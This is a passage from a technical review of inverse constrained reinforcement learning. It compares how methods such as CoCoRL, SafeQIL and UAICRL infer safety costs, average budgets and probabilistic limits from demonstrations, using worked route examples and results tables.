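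This is correct for a single task, and it makes training simpler. It also lets researchers directly use advances in inverse reinforcement learning, including methods that learn from recordings without access to the environment. The drawback is theoretical, because the guarantees that Kim and colleagues prove require a bounded set of costs, and a set that contains every multiple of each cost is unbounded. Hugessen and colleagues reply that methods with deep neural networks usually fall outside those guarantees anyway.

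They report that their version does as well as or better than earlier methods on simulated robots. It modifies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by limiting the learned cost, estimating future reward and future cost separately, and periodically resetting the network's last layer. They reset the layer because a network trained for a long time on one cost adapts slowly to the next. The robot tasks come from the benchmark by Liu, Luo and others, whose standard demonstrations contain no violations. A large penalty and a budget of zero predict the same behaviour there, so the results support the simpler training procedure but can't show which model describes a demonstrator who sometimes violates the constraint.

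One of the additions even works against such demonstrators. Hugessen and colleagues add the average squared cost of the demonstrated state-action pairs to the training loss, reasoning that safe demonstrations should have zero cost. Suppose the detour's cost stays at zero and the shortcut's cost is c. For a small increase in c, the training objective gains p − 0.2 per unit, where p is the agent's share of shortcut trips, and loses 0.4c per unit through the squared term. At τ = 1 the two balance at c = 1.76, where the agent takes the shortcut on 90% of trips. If a driver never uses the shortcut, the extra term does not affect the shortcut's cost.

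Hugessen and colleagues want to learn safety rules from existing controllers, such as power grid operators, and then train better controllers that respect those rules. The new controllers may have different rewards from the old ones. Yue and colleagues warn that a change in reward can cancel a learned correction, as happens when the shortcut's reward rises to 12.

An observer can use the simpler training and still keep a budget. The learned penalty of 5.39 can serve as the cost function, and the demonstrator's average total cost, 0.2 × 5.39 = 1.08, can serve as the budget. The observer can calculate this extra number from the demonstrations. When the pay rises to 12, a constrained learning algorithm with this budget finds a multiplier of 1.37 and returns to a share of 20%.

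### When demonstrators do have budgets

Lindner and colleagues prove that one penalty can't always explain optimal demonstrators with different rewards, even when the observer knows the rewards. In their example, an agent chooses between two actions and may take each at most half of the time, so tossing a fair coin is the only permitted policy. An agent without a budget will toss a coin only if the two penalties are equal when both actions have a reward of 1, and only if the penalties differ by 1 when the rewards are 0 and 1. No single pair of penalties meets both conditions. Similarly, a perfectly optimising driver with a budget of 0.2 mixes the two routes, but a penalty can explain this only if it is 4 when the shortcut's reward is 10 and 6 when the reward is 12.

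Lindner and colleagues tested a shared penalty directly in 10-by-10 gridworlds, where agents collected rewards at 20 goal cells and constraints limited how often they could visit 10 other cells. The researchers drew the costs and budgets at random, so most budgets allowed some violations. They compared their own method, CoCoRL, which treats mixtures of the demonstrators' behaviour as safe, with several versions of inverse reinforcement learning. One version, the fixed-penalty model, was given every demonstrator's reward and learned a single penalty that all of them shared.

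Across 100 random grids, CoCoRL returned safe policies, and none of the penalty methods did. The penalty methods came closest to safety when the new rewards had the same distribution as the demonstrators', but they still caused many violations. CoCoRL also stayed safe when the goals moved, and when it learned in a grid where 20% of actions were random and then acted in a deterministic one.

The second experiment simulated a four-way intersection. The demonstrators turned left or right, and the new agent had to drive straight. With the learned penalty, agents mostly avoided crashes, which would also have lowered their reward, but they ignored the speed limit and the required distance to other cars. Violations became much more frequent when the reward changed. Lindner and colleagues think this was probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

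With few demonstrations at the intersection, CoCoRL inferred a small safe set, and the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it. The car then fell back on a default controller that stopped before the junction and earned no reward. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards.

CoCoRL makes the same prediction as a budget without identifying the budget. Suppose the observer sees one driver who takes the shortcut on 15% of trips and another who never does, although both would accept up to 20%. The safe set then contains every share from 0 to 15%. An agent with a reward of 12 for the shortcut uses it on 15% of trips and earns 6.9. This is safe because the inferred limit is below the true one, but the agent could earn 7.2 at 20%.

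These experiments can't show that real demonstrators have budgets, because Lindner and colleagues generated all the demonstrations by optimising under one. If the drivers responded to a fixed penalty instead, fitting a budget would cause the opposite error. Suppose a penalty of 5.39 applies to everyone at τ = 1, and the log includes a driver paid 12, who takes the shortcut on 65% of trips, and one paid 4, who almost never does. The safe set then allows the shortcut on up to 65% of trips. A noisy agent paid 8 and constrained to that set would take it on 65% of trips, while drivers with that pay take it on only 3.3%.

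### One cost, a different price for each task

Learning one constraint from several tasks is an older idea. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) argues that an explicit set of forbidden states is more useful in safety-critical settings than a penalty added to the objective, and that a constraint shared by many tasks helps an agent generalise. Its method samples trajectories that are better than the demonstrations, treats them as unsafe, and looks for a forbidden set that explains why the demonstrators avoided them. It deals only with hard constraints, which need no penalty weight.

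Kim and colleagues extend the idea to costs with a limit. In their single-task version, the observer doesn't know the true cost but has a set of candidates that contains it. The learner then solves

maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(π_E) for every candidate cost c.

The learner may therefore violate no more than the demonstrator did under any candidate, and since the true cost is one of them, it's at least as safe as the demonstrator. The algorithm alternates between two steps:

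1. For the current candidate c, find the best policy with the limit β = J_c(π_E).
2. Choose the candidate under which the policies found so far exceed the demonstrator's total by the most, with a term that keeps successive choices from jumping around.

Kim and colleagues prove that one of the rounds yields a policy that earns at least as much as the demonstrator, and that its excess cost under the true constraint shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal. Suppose the legal third road is open, and a driver takes the shortcut on 20% of trips but needlessly takes the detour on half of the rest, earning 7.6 on average. If the only candidate is a cost on the closed road, the learner also takes the shortcut on 20% of trips but takes the third road on all the others, and earns 8.4.

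The result depends on the choice of candidates. If they also include a cost on each legal road, the learner has to copy the driver's shares exactly, and MCE-ICRL runs the same risk with learned features. Kim and colleagues therefore combine demonstrations from several tasks with different known rewards. The tasks share one cost, but each has its own multiplier. Kim and colleagues point out that the impossibility result of Lindner and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the penalty λc can be 4 in one task and 6 in another.

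For a task that no one has demonstrated, the limit determines the multiplier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the right limit for a new task isn't obvious. They set it to zero for all tasks and assume that the demonstrators' average total under the true cost is at most zero. If costs were non-negative, this limit would ban all violations. The algorithm would then discard the true cost if even one demonstrator committed a violation, because it keeps only candidates under which every demonstrator's total is zero or less.

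But Kim and colleagues allow costs between −1 and 1, and a limit of zero can represent a shared budget as long as the candidate costs include negative values. Subtracting 0.2 from both costs in the two-route example makes the shortcut cost 0.8 and the detour −0.2. If the driver takes the shortcut on a fraction p of trips, the average cost per trip is p − 0.2, which is at most zero exactly when p is at most 20%. An agent that learned this cost would keep to 20% when the pay rose to 12.

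Kim and colleagues also state when the demonstrations determine the cost up to scale. They require as many different optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, all of whom use up the limit, and they look for a cost that gives all of them the same total. A constant cost always meets this condition because it gives every policy the same total, so the condition can't identify the true cost. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal. Their more practical result assumes that tasks are drawn at random from a distribution. With enough tasks, an agent trained under the learned cost is, averaged over new tasks, nearly as safe as the demonstrators and gets nearly as much reward.

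Kim and colleagues tested their method on simulated ants that had a speed limit or a forbidden region. The method recovered both constraints when the cost was restricted to a linear function of speed or position. When they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the learner got more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

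The multi-task test used a maze whose walls the ant could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. Each of the ten tasks had a different combination of start and goal. A network trained on a single task learned walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Neither averaging ten separately trained networks nor taking their maximum helped. One network trained on all ten tasks recovered most of the maze. This is good evidence that varied tasks reduce false constraints, but it is little evidence about budgets, because a limit of zero on this cost forbids the walls outright.

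### Moving a learned cost to another robot

MCE-ICRL learns the product of a penalty weight and a cost function, so its result could serve as a fixed penalty or as a cost function with a limit. Baert and colleagues tested whether the learned function transfers to other agents by learning it from the simulated ant and then applying it to an ant with two disabled legs and to a simple point robot. The point robot also had a different task, moving anticlockwise in a circle 10 units from its starting position.

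In both cases, MCE-ICRL's cost function led to slightly better reward and violation results, averaged over ten runs, than the one from Anwar and colleagues' method. It did much better on both measures than the cost functions from VICRL and the classifier method GACL.

The tests couldn't distinguish a budget from a penalty. One reason is that the demonstrators almost never broke the rule against moving in the ant's easier direction, so their average cost was about zero. A budget of zero predicts no violations under any reward, and so does a large enough penalty. The two models would differ only if the new reward made a violation worth more than the learned penalty, and none of the tests was designed to do that.

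The second reason is that Baert and colleagues trained the new agents with reward constrained policy optimisation, which adjusts a multiplier during training until the agent keeps within a limit. The new agents therefore had a new penalty for each violation, and the original penalties mattered only for their relative sizes. With a fixed penalty, the agents would have kept the original multiplier.

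A test to distinguish a budget from a fixed penalty would need demonstrators with a positive budget that binds. Experimenters would learn the cost, raise the reward for violating, and train one agent with the old penalty and another with the old limit. They would then compare both agents with a new demonstrator who has the same budget and the higher reward. The two-route example suggests that the difference could be large, since at τ = 1 the violation rate would be 65% with the old penalty and 20% with the old limit.

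### Putting safety into the action values

A recent method goes further than a fixed penalty and has no separate cost at all. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present SafeQIL, which puts reward and safety into a single action value Q(s, a). A classifier estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations, and each step then counts as

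φ(s) · r(s, a) + (1 − φ(s)) · log φ(s).

The agent receives nearly the full task reward in familiar states, but in unfamiliar ones it receives little of the reward and a penalty that grows as φ(s) approaches zero. SafeQIL also caps the value of actions in unfamiliar states at the value of what a demonstrator did in a similar state. A high reward is therefore less likely to draw the agent into states that no one has shown to be safe.

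Papadopoulos and Vouros designed SafeQIL as an alternative to Anwar and colleagues' cost for whole episodes. Under that cost, a single doubtful step makes the entire episode count as a violation, so the agent gains nothing by returning to safety. Under SafeQIL, the agent earns the task reward again as soon as it returns to familiar states.

SafeQIL belongs with the penalty methods, because nothing limits the agent's total cost. It's also harder to transfer than an ordinary penalty, because its action values already include the task reward and a change in reward means training again. The classifier treats every state that demonstrators didn't visit as suspect, even if no rule forbids it. If the legal third road opened after the recordings, it would count as unsafe.

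Papadopoulos and Vouros collected 40 demonstrations for each of four navigation tasks from people at a keyboard, who never violated a constraint. The table shows the results of their method, VICRL and an agent trained on the reward alone, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | People: reward | Reward alone: cost | SafeQIL: reward | SafeQIL: cost | VICRL: reward | VICRL: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
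| Reach a goal | 11.4 | 49 | 5.3 | 34 | 21.9 | 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 | 392 | 27.1 | 29 | 26.3 | 5 |
| Press a button | 14.1 | 299 | −3.8 | 70 | −14.1 | 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5 | 245 | −0.6 | 57 | −9.1 | 56 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% on the first task and by 76% to 93% on the others. VICRL had a lower cost on three of the four tasks, but it lost far more reward on the last two. SafeQIL's reward on those two was also negative, while people earned 14.1 and 7.5, so neither method learned the tasks. The button task results are also very uncertain, because the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost, 73, exceeds its mean.

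People demonstrated these tasks with zero violations, so a budget and a large penalty make the same prediction. None of the learned agents came close to zero violations on all four tasks.

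## What if demonstrators limit the chance of a large violation rather than the average?

Trips with costs of 0, 0 and 9 meet an average budget of 3, and two of the three trips have costs of at most 3. The costs of 1, 4 and 4 from the energy example have the same average, but only one of the three is at most 3. If 99 trips have a cost of 3.03 each and one has a cost of 0, the average is just under 3, but only 1% of trips have costs of at most 3.

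A demonstrator who cares about single episodes may therefore follow a probabilistic constraint instead. With C for the total discounted cost of one episode, the constraint is

P(C ≤ β) ≥ δ,

where δ is again the required share of episodes. At δ = 1 it becomes a hard constraint. In the two-route example, where the shortcut costs 1, a limit of β = 0.5 with δ = 0.8 allows the shortcut on 20% of trips, exactly as an average budget of 0.2 does. The two kinds of limit differ only when violations vary in size.

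### What an average implies about single episodes

Costs are never negative, so the episodes that cost at least β contribute at least β · P(C ≥ β) to the average. Dividing by β gives Markov's inequality:

P(C ≥ β) ≤ J_c(π) / β.

Gaurav's thesis uses Markov's inequality, under the name Chebyshev, to prove that an average cost of at most β(1 − δ) guarantees P(C ≤ β) ≥ δ. For example, an average of at most 1.2 guarantees that at least 60% of episodes stay within 3. This is the best possible bound given only the average. If 41% of episodes cost just over 3 and the rest cost nothing, the average is about 1.23, but only 59% of episodes stay within 3.

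The converse needs a limit on how much one episode can cost. If the costs are 3, 3 and 12, replacing the 12 with 1,200 raises the average without changing the share of episodes within 3. If no episode can cost more than C_max, then

J_c(π) ≤ δβ + (1 − δ) C_max.

This can still be a weak limit. Gaurav's gridworld has episodes of up to 50 steps, and each step has a cost of at most 1. With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.6, the average cost per episode could be as high as 20.6.

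*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives a probabilistic guarantee from an average. Its total undiscounted cost for an episode is the number of unsafe steps minus the permitted chance of failure. Keeping the average of this total at or below zero keeps the chance of any unsafe step within the permitted level. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the permitted chance is 5%, a policy that fails in 1% of episodes, with ten unsafe steps each time, fails less often than permitted but averages 0.1 unsafe steps per episode, above the limit of 0.05.

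An agent that works with the probability directly avoids this waste, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds under which it gets a better trade-off between reward and safety. But the probability is hard to compute. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewrites the constraint as a limit on a quantile of the episode's total cost. The smallest cost that at least a share δ of episodes stay within must not exceed β. The paper illustrates the need for this with two paths, where the one with the lower average cost has a high chance of a very costly episode.

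### Learning a cost from a chance limit

One could apply the guarantee from Markov's inequality to the inverse problem by running the fixed-budget algorithm of Gaurav and colleagues with β(1 − δ) in place of β, but this would mainly change the unit of the learned cost, because cost and budget scale together.

Gaurav therefore also proposes a direct method, inverse probabilistic constraint learning. It keeps the alternation between policy and cost, but replaces both averages with probabilities:

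1. **Policy step.** Find the policy that maximises J_r(π) subject to P(C ≤ β) ≥ δ under the current cost, and add it to the set Π of policies found so far.
2. **Cost step.** Find the cost that makes the smallest P(C > β) among the policies in Π as large as possible, while the demonstrator still satisfies P(C ≤ β) ≥ δ.

In practice the cost step uses the same weighted mixture of policies as the fixed-budget algorithm.

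Gradient methods cannot use these probabilities as they stand. P(C ≤ β) is the average of an indicator that is 1 when C ≤ β and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero except at the jump, so a small change in the cost gives no signal. Gaurav replaces the indicator with a smooth curve,

h(C) = ½ − ½ (C − β) / √( (C − β)² + ε ),

where ε is a small positive number. The curve is close to 1 well below β, equals ½ at β and is close to 0 well above it. Gaurav prefers it to the usual sigmoid because its slope shrinks more slowly away from β, so episodes far from the limit still contribute to learning.

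Gaurav's formula for the policy gradient contains a mistake. For a given episode, the total cost doesn't depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient needs only a term that makes low-cost episodes more likely. He adds a second term for the policy's effect on the cost of its own actions, which counts that effect twice. The extra term is zero when the cost depends only on the state, as it does in all his tasks except CartPole.

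Gaurav's convergence theorem states that, with finitely many policies, the idealised procedure ends with the demonstrator's policy, but the printed proof doesn't establish this. The proof assumes that the procedure has stopped at some other policy, then gives every time step the same cost, large enough to push every episode over β. All the policies in Π then violate the constraint, but so does the demonstrator, which the cost step doesn't allow.

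Using the demonstrator's true cost fixes the step. The demonstrator satisfies the true constraint, and every policy in Π earns at least as much reward. If no other policy earns the same reward, the policies in Π earn more, so they must break the true constraint. The cost step could then have ruled them all out, and the procedure would not have stopped. This argument requires the observer's δ to equal the demonstrator's.

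### Averaging the worst episodes

Gaurav compares his method with UAICRL, a method for random environments from Xu and Liu's *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Xu and Liu argue that human experts are often cautious about bad luck, so an agent that limits only its average cost can't reproduce their behaviour. Their agent instead limits the conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes. For example, episode costs of 1, 4 and 4 have the same average as costs of 0, 0 and 9, but the conditional value at risk for the worst third of episodes is 4 in the first case and 9 in the second.

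A limit on the average cost of the worst 1 − δ of episodes falls between the other two limits in Markov's argument. If the average over all episodes is at most β(1 − δ), the costliest 1 − δ of episodes average at most β, because they can't contribute more than the total. If those episodes average at most β, the lowest cost among them is at most β. Every remaining episode also has a cost of at most β, so P(C ≤ β) ≥ δ. In the two-route example, if all three limits use β = 0.2, an average limit allows the shortcut on 20% of trips, a probabilistic limit with δ = 0.75 allows it on 25%, and a limit on the average cost of the worst quarter of trips allows it on only 5%.

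To compute the limit, the agent needs the whole distribution of future cost. Xu and Liu train a network to predict the quantiles of this distribution from each state. The training uses the fact that the future cost has the same distribution as the next step's cost plus γ times the future cost from the next state. The policy step then adjusts a multiplier, as in other constrained methods. The cost step uses the likelihood from Anwar and colleagues and doesn't use the distribution.

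UAICRL also addresses a separate kind of uncertainty, about behaviour unlike the cost network's training data. It uses a generative model to produce more trajectories resembling the demonstrations or the agent's own episodes, and trains the cost network on these too. Subramanian and colleagues' confidence level likewise concerns uncertainty about the inferred constraint, so it is not a value of δ.

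Xu and Liu tested UAICRL in three gridworlds where the environment replaced 1% of actions with random ones. It broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of episodes, compared with 53%, 33% and 63% for Anwar and colleagues' method. Xu and Liu also gave agents the true constraint of a noisy HalfCheetah task, to test the policy step alone. Limiting the worst quarter of episodes usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average, but sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward. The robot and driving tasks come from the benchmark whose standard demonstrations contain no violations, so results on them don't show whether UAICRL can recover a limit that demonstrators sometimes exceed.

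### Results when the observer knows β and δ

Gaurav trained demonstrators under a probabilistic constraint and gave the learning algorithms the same β and δ. The tables show averages over five runs. "Reduced budget" is the fixed-budget algorithm with a budget of β(1 − δ), and "direct" is his new method.

| Task | Cost error: reduced budget | Direct | Xu and Liu | Distance between visits: reduced budget | Direct | Xu and Liu |
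|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 4.07 |
| CartPole | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 4.86 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 7.33 | 6.62 | 13.08 |

The direct method learned a more accurate cost than the reduced-budget method on three tasks and matched the demonstrator's visits better on all four. Some of these gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. On HalfCheetah the distances differ by 0.71, while the reduced-budget method's standard deviation is 5.46. The two methods also train their policies with different algorithms on the robots and CartPole, so the type of constraint may not explain the whole difference.

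The next table gives the share of the learned agent's episodes that stayed within β.

| Task | β | Required share δ | Reduced budget | Direct | Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| CartPole | 20 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Ant | 15 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 15 | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Gaurav concludes that the reduced budget makes agents more conservative than necessary. One would expect this because Markov's bound is loose, but each method measures the share with its own learned cost, so a method that learns smaller costs gets a higher share without behaving more carefully. The share can also be too low. On the two robots, a cost of 0.16 on every step pushes a full-length episode over 15, so a network that assigns at least that much to every action, even safe ones, would produce shares of zero if all episodes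 ran to full length. Gaurav also ran UAICRL with a quantile limit, a version that Xu and Liu had not studied, which makes it a weak baseline.

The direct method's averages on CartPole and Ant barely exceed the required 0.7. The standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.32, so some of the five runs must have been below 0.7.

In another gridworld, some starting cells lie inside the forbidden region, so some episodes violate the constraint whatever the agent does. Gaurav set β to 0.99 and δ to 0.6. The direct method recovered a suitable constraint, while the fixed-budget algorithm, with a reduced budget of 0.396, had difficulty doing so. He shows pictures of the learned costs but does not report numerical errors.

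Gaurav ran the direct method on one set of CartPole demonstrations with δ = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. A higher δ led to a cost that forbade less, because the observer must explain the same demonstrations while keeping more of them within β, and can do so only by lowering some costs. The learned agents behaved much like the demonstrator in all three cases, so these demonstrations didn't determine δ. On the HighD recordings, the cost learned with δ = 0.9 similarly marked none of the driving as a violation, while the one learned with δ = 0.5 marked some of it.

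In a simpler problem, assuming the wrong δ can make the agent take the shortcut too often. Suppose the observer of the two-route driver assumes δ = 0.6. The observer must infer that the shortcut costs more than β, since otherwise there would be no constraint, and the agent then takes the shortcut on 40% of trips. If the observer assumes δ = 0.9, the demonstrator's 80% share of detours is too low for the shortcut to cost more than β, so the agent takes it on every trip. Only δ = 0.8 reproduces the demonstrator's 20%. With an average budget, rescaling the cost could compensate for a wrong β, but it can't compensate for a wrong δ, because a probability has no unit. Gaurav lists the need to choose δ in advance among the method's limitations.

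### Telling the two limits apart

Suppose drivers can also take a second closed road, which has a reward of 14 and a cost of 3. The shortcut has a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the detour has a reward of 6 and no cost. One driver keeps the average cost at or below 1.4, and another keeps the cost at or below 1 on at least 80% of trips. Both do best by taking the shortcut on 80% of trips and the second closed road on 20%. Their logs are identical, including the spread of costs, but their choices differ once the roads change.

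| Change | Average limit: detour / shortcut / second road | Chance limit: detour / shortcut / second road |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 / 80% / 20% | 0 / 80% / 20% |
| second road costs 7 instead of 3 | 0 / 93% / 7% | 0 / 80% / 20% |
| second road pays 20 instead of 14 | 53% / 0 / 47% | 0 / 80% / 20% |
| shortcut costs 1.2 instead of 1 | 0 / 89% / 11% | 80% / 0 / 20% |

Making a large violation worse doesn't affect the driver with the chance limit, because the trip already counts as a failure. Raising the shortcut's cost slightly above 1, however, changes that driver's behaviour completely. The observer can therefore learn from this driver which trips cost more than 1, but not how much more. For the driver with the average limit, the size of each cost matters, and a single trip that costs 1.4 has no special significance.

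*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves a related result about attitudes to risk. Two attitudes can explain the same behaviour in one environment even though a policy that is nearly optimal under one is far from optimal under the other. Demonstrations in several environments can resolve the ambiguity.

When the observer can't change the stakes, a detailed log may still help distinguish a chance limit from an average limit. If drivers can choose closed stretches of any length, a driver with a chance limit has no reason to go slightly over β. That driver's costs should pile up at or just below β, with a gap above it and a few much larger values. A wide spread on its own is weaker evidence, since randomness in the environment produces it too.

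Behaviour within an episode can also show which kind of limit a demonstrator follows. Suppose a courier makes ten trips a day and wants at least 80% of days to be free of violations. If roadworks force the first trip onto a closed road, that day already has a violation, so the courier can take closed roads for the other nine trips without lowering the share of violation-free days. A courier with an average budget still has a reason to avoid closed roads, because every further violation uses some of the budget. An observer can look for this difference by comparing days that began with an unavoidable violation with other days.

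Gaurav's agents can't learn to behave like the first courier because their policies depend on the current state, which doesn't include a running total of the cost in the standard versions of these tasks.

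## How many demonstrations does it take to measure a budget, and have methods been tested on it?

If a demonstrator limits the average cost and the budget binds, then J_c(π_E) = β. An observer who knows the cost can therefore estimate the budget by averaging the cost of the recorded episodes. The error of this estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations n:

standard error = s / √n,

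where s is the standard deviation of the cost of one episode. If an episode has at most one violation, with a cost of 1, then s = √(β(1 − β)).

If the true violation rate is 5%, an estimate from 50 demonstrations has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95 / 50) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. A log of 50 demonstrations has 2.5 violations on average, and the estimated rate is between 0 and 10% in 96% of cases. Gaurav and colleagues worked with logs of this size, as did Baert and colleagues on most tasks. Baert and colleagues had only 20 demonstrations for Ant and one of the driving tasks, and 10 for HalfCheetah. With 10 demonstrations, the standard error at the same rate is 7 points, which is larger than the 5% budget.

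Fixing the budget in advance only moves the error into the scale of the cost. Suppose the observer of the two-route driver sets β = 0.1 and has 50 trips. The true share of shortcuts is 20%, but the share in the log could be 14% or 26%, each about one standard error off. The algorithm would then give the shortcut a cost of 0.1/0.14 = 0.71 or 0.1/0.26 = 0.38, and the agent would take it on 14% or 26% of trips.

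MCE-ICRL limits each of up to 64 features to the demonstrators' average, and some of these averages will be too low by chance. The agent must respect all the limits at once, so limits that are too loose don't compensate for those that are too tight. Adding a tolerance of one or two standard errors to each limit would allow for this.

Rare, large violations are harder to measure than frequent, small ones. Suppose a demonstrator commits ten violations in one episode out of 200 and none in the others. The average cost is again 0.05, but s is 0.71 instead of 0.22, so the observer needs about ten times as many demonstrations for the same accuracy. A log of 50 episodes would contain no violations 78% of the time.

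The number of demonstrations from each person also matters. If 1,000 motorists contribute one trip each and 50 trips contain a violation, every motorist may have a budget of 5%, or one in twenty may break the rule on every trip. Telling these cases apart requires repeated trips by the same people.

### A small budget or a ban?

A log of 50 episodes without a violation is compatible with both a ban and a budget. A demonstrator with a violation rate of 5.8% would produce such a log one time in twenty, so with 95% confidence the observer can conclude only that the rate is below about 6%.

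The table gives the number of demonstrations an observer needs to see at least one violation, and the number needed to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the budget.

| Violation rate | At least one violation, 95% sure | At least one violation, 99% sure | Standard error of a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 21 | 400 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 1,900 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 99,900 |

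One violation refutes a ban only if demonstrators never break it by accident. If people who accept a ban still break it in 1% of episodes, the observer has to tell that rate from a budget of 5%. This takes 181 demonstrations if the observer infers a budget from five or more violations and wants less than a 5% chance of mistaking a ban for a budget, or a budget for a ban.

The loss from misjudging a budget depends on how much reward is at stake. In the two-route example, an agent that treats a 5% budget as a ban loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 reward per trip. If the shortcut's reward were 106 instead of 10, the agent would lose 5 per trip.

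### When the demonstrator's cost is not the budget

More data reduces the sampling error but not the error from a wrong assumption about the demonstrator. Suppose a driver has a budget of 5% but also misses the turn for the detour on 2% of the other trips. As trips accumulate, the observed violation rate converges to 6.9%. With 50 trips, this bias of 1.9 points is smaller than the standard error. Beyond about 180 trips, the bias is larger than the standard error, and recording more trips makes the observer more confident in a wrong estimate.

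Artificial demonstrators can miss their budget too. The training algorithm that Gaurav and colleagues used for most of their simulated tasks doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the budget, although they report that it approximately did. If they redrew every set of demonstrations that exceeded the budget β, violations in the remaining sets would average less than β. For the two-route driver, the remaining 50-trip logs would contain 16% shortcuts on average instead of 20%.

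A demonstrator may also have no reason to use the budget. In the standard CartPole task, the reward is the same wherever the cart balances the pole. If that also holds in Gaurav and colleagues' versions, a violation brings no extra reward. A demonstrator who leaves the forbidden region after 20 steps incurs a discounted cost of 18, and one who leaves after 60 steps incurs 45. Both are optimal and within the budget of 50, so the budget could not be inferred from any number of demonstrations.

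### Discounted and undiscounted cost

The budget in a constrained decision problem usually limits a discounted total, while people tend to count violations. At γ = 0.99, a violation at the start of an episode counts as 1, and one 160 steps later counts as 0.2. A discounted budget of 0.2 therefore allows a demonstrator to break the rule at the start of 20% of episodes, or 160 steps into every episode.

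The mismatch matters most when the observer applies the budget to a new task. Suppose a driver takes the closed road on 20% of trips, no matter how late in the trip it comes up, and reaches it after 10 steps. An observer who discounts at 0.99 measures a budget of 0.2 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.18. In a town where the closed road comes after 160 steps, this budget lets an agent take it on up to 90% of trips.

Gaurav and colleagues used discounting in some tasks but not in the gridworlds, so their budgets don't mean the same thing across tasks. Baert and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 to match features but evaluated their agents by undiscounted reward and by the share of time steps with a violation.

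### What the usual measures miss

Most studies judge a method by the error of the learned cost, the violation rate, the total reward, and the distance between the agent's distribution of visits and the demonstrator's (probability moved times how far it moves).

These measures can be misleading even in the three-road example, where a demonstrator with a budget of 0.2 earns 8.4 by mixing the shortcut with the legal third road. The table compares three learned constraints, taking the distance between any two roads to be one unit.

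| Learned constraint | Error of the cost | Distance between visits | Violation rate | Reward | Average true cost minus 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut costs 1, budget 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 40% | 8.8 | +0.2 |
| Shortcut costs 0.5, budget 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 20% | 8.4 | 0 |
| Shortcut costs 1, budget 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 8.0 | −0.2 |

The constraint in the second row is the correct one expressed in different units, yet it has the worst cost error. The ban scores best on violation rate, and the agent that breaks the rule twice as often as the demonstrator scores best on reward. The correct row scores best on the distance between visits, but that measure gives the same value to an agent that is too strict and one that is too loose.

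Reward and violations together are no substitute for the last column either, unless the study compares both with the demonstrator's.

The cost error has the advantage of separating the limits of the network from the limits of the inference. When Gaurav and colleagues trained their network directly on the true cost, the error was zero to two decimal places on all six tasks, so their method's errors of 0.02 to 0.08 come from learning the cost from behaviour. But the cost error does not account for β.

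The distance between visits depends on the geometry of the task. Moving 5% of visits from a legal cell to a forbidden cell next to it adds only 0.05, while moving 5% of visits between two harmless cells ten steps apart adds 0.5. Even two logs of 50 trips by the same two-route driver differ by 6 percentage points on average, so an agent can't be expected to come closer than that. Gaurav and colleagues' tables don't include the distance between two sets of demonstrations from the same demonstrator, which would show how close an agent could be expected to come on each task.

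Yue and colleagues report the measure closest to a test of the budget, plotting the discounted total cost of the learned policy next to the demonstrator's. But their algorithms receive the budget as an input, so a match shows that the agent reaches a known limit with a learned cost, without having to infer that limit.

### Has any study tested whether a method recovers the budget?

A convincing test would have to include demonstrators with several different positive budgets and compare each budget with the one the method infers. The table shows how close the main studies come to such a test.

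| Study | Demonstrators' limit | Learner's limit | What the study varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaurav and colleagues | a positive β for each task | apparently the same β | the learner's β in two gridworlds |
| Gaurav's thesis, chance limits | β and δ for each task | the same β and δ | the δ that the learner assumes |
| Baert and colleagues | almost no violations | the demonstrators' average | temperature, randomness, type of robot |
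| Yue and colleagues (2024) | a known threshold | the same threshold | the strategy for exploring |
| Subramanian and colleagues | no violations on the robots | a small value set by hand | confidence, number of demonstrations |
| Papadimitriou and Brown | a fixed penalty, no budget | none | the margins between groups |
| Kim and colleagues | zero | zero | the number of tasks |
| Lindner and colleagues | random budgets | a set of demonstrated behaviour | budgets, rewards, dynamics |

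None of these studies varies the demonstrators' budget and reports how well the method recovers it. In the first and second rows, the learner is given the limit, so there is no estimate to check. The closest test is Gaurav and colleagues' gridworld experiment, which used three budgets but may have varied only the learner's.

Lindner and colleagues varied the true budgets, and their results are the best evidence that an observer can learn a positive limit from behaviour. But they judge their method by how safely new agents act and how much reward they earn, which doesn't show how far each inferred limit was from the true one. In the benchmark by Liu, Luo and others, the violations came from random actions, so there was no budget to recover.

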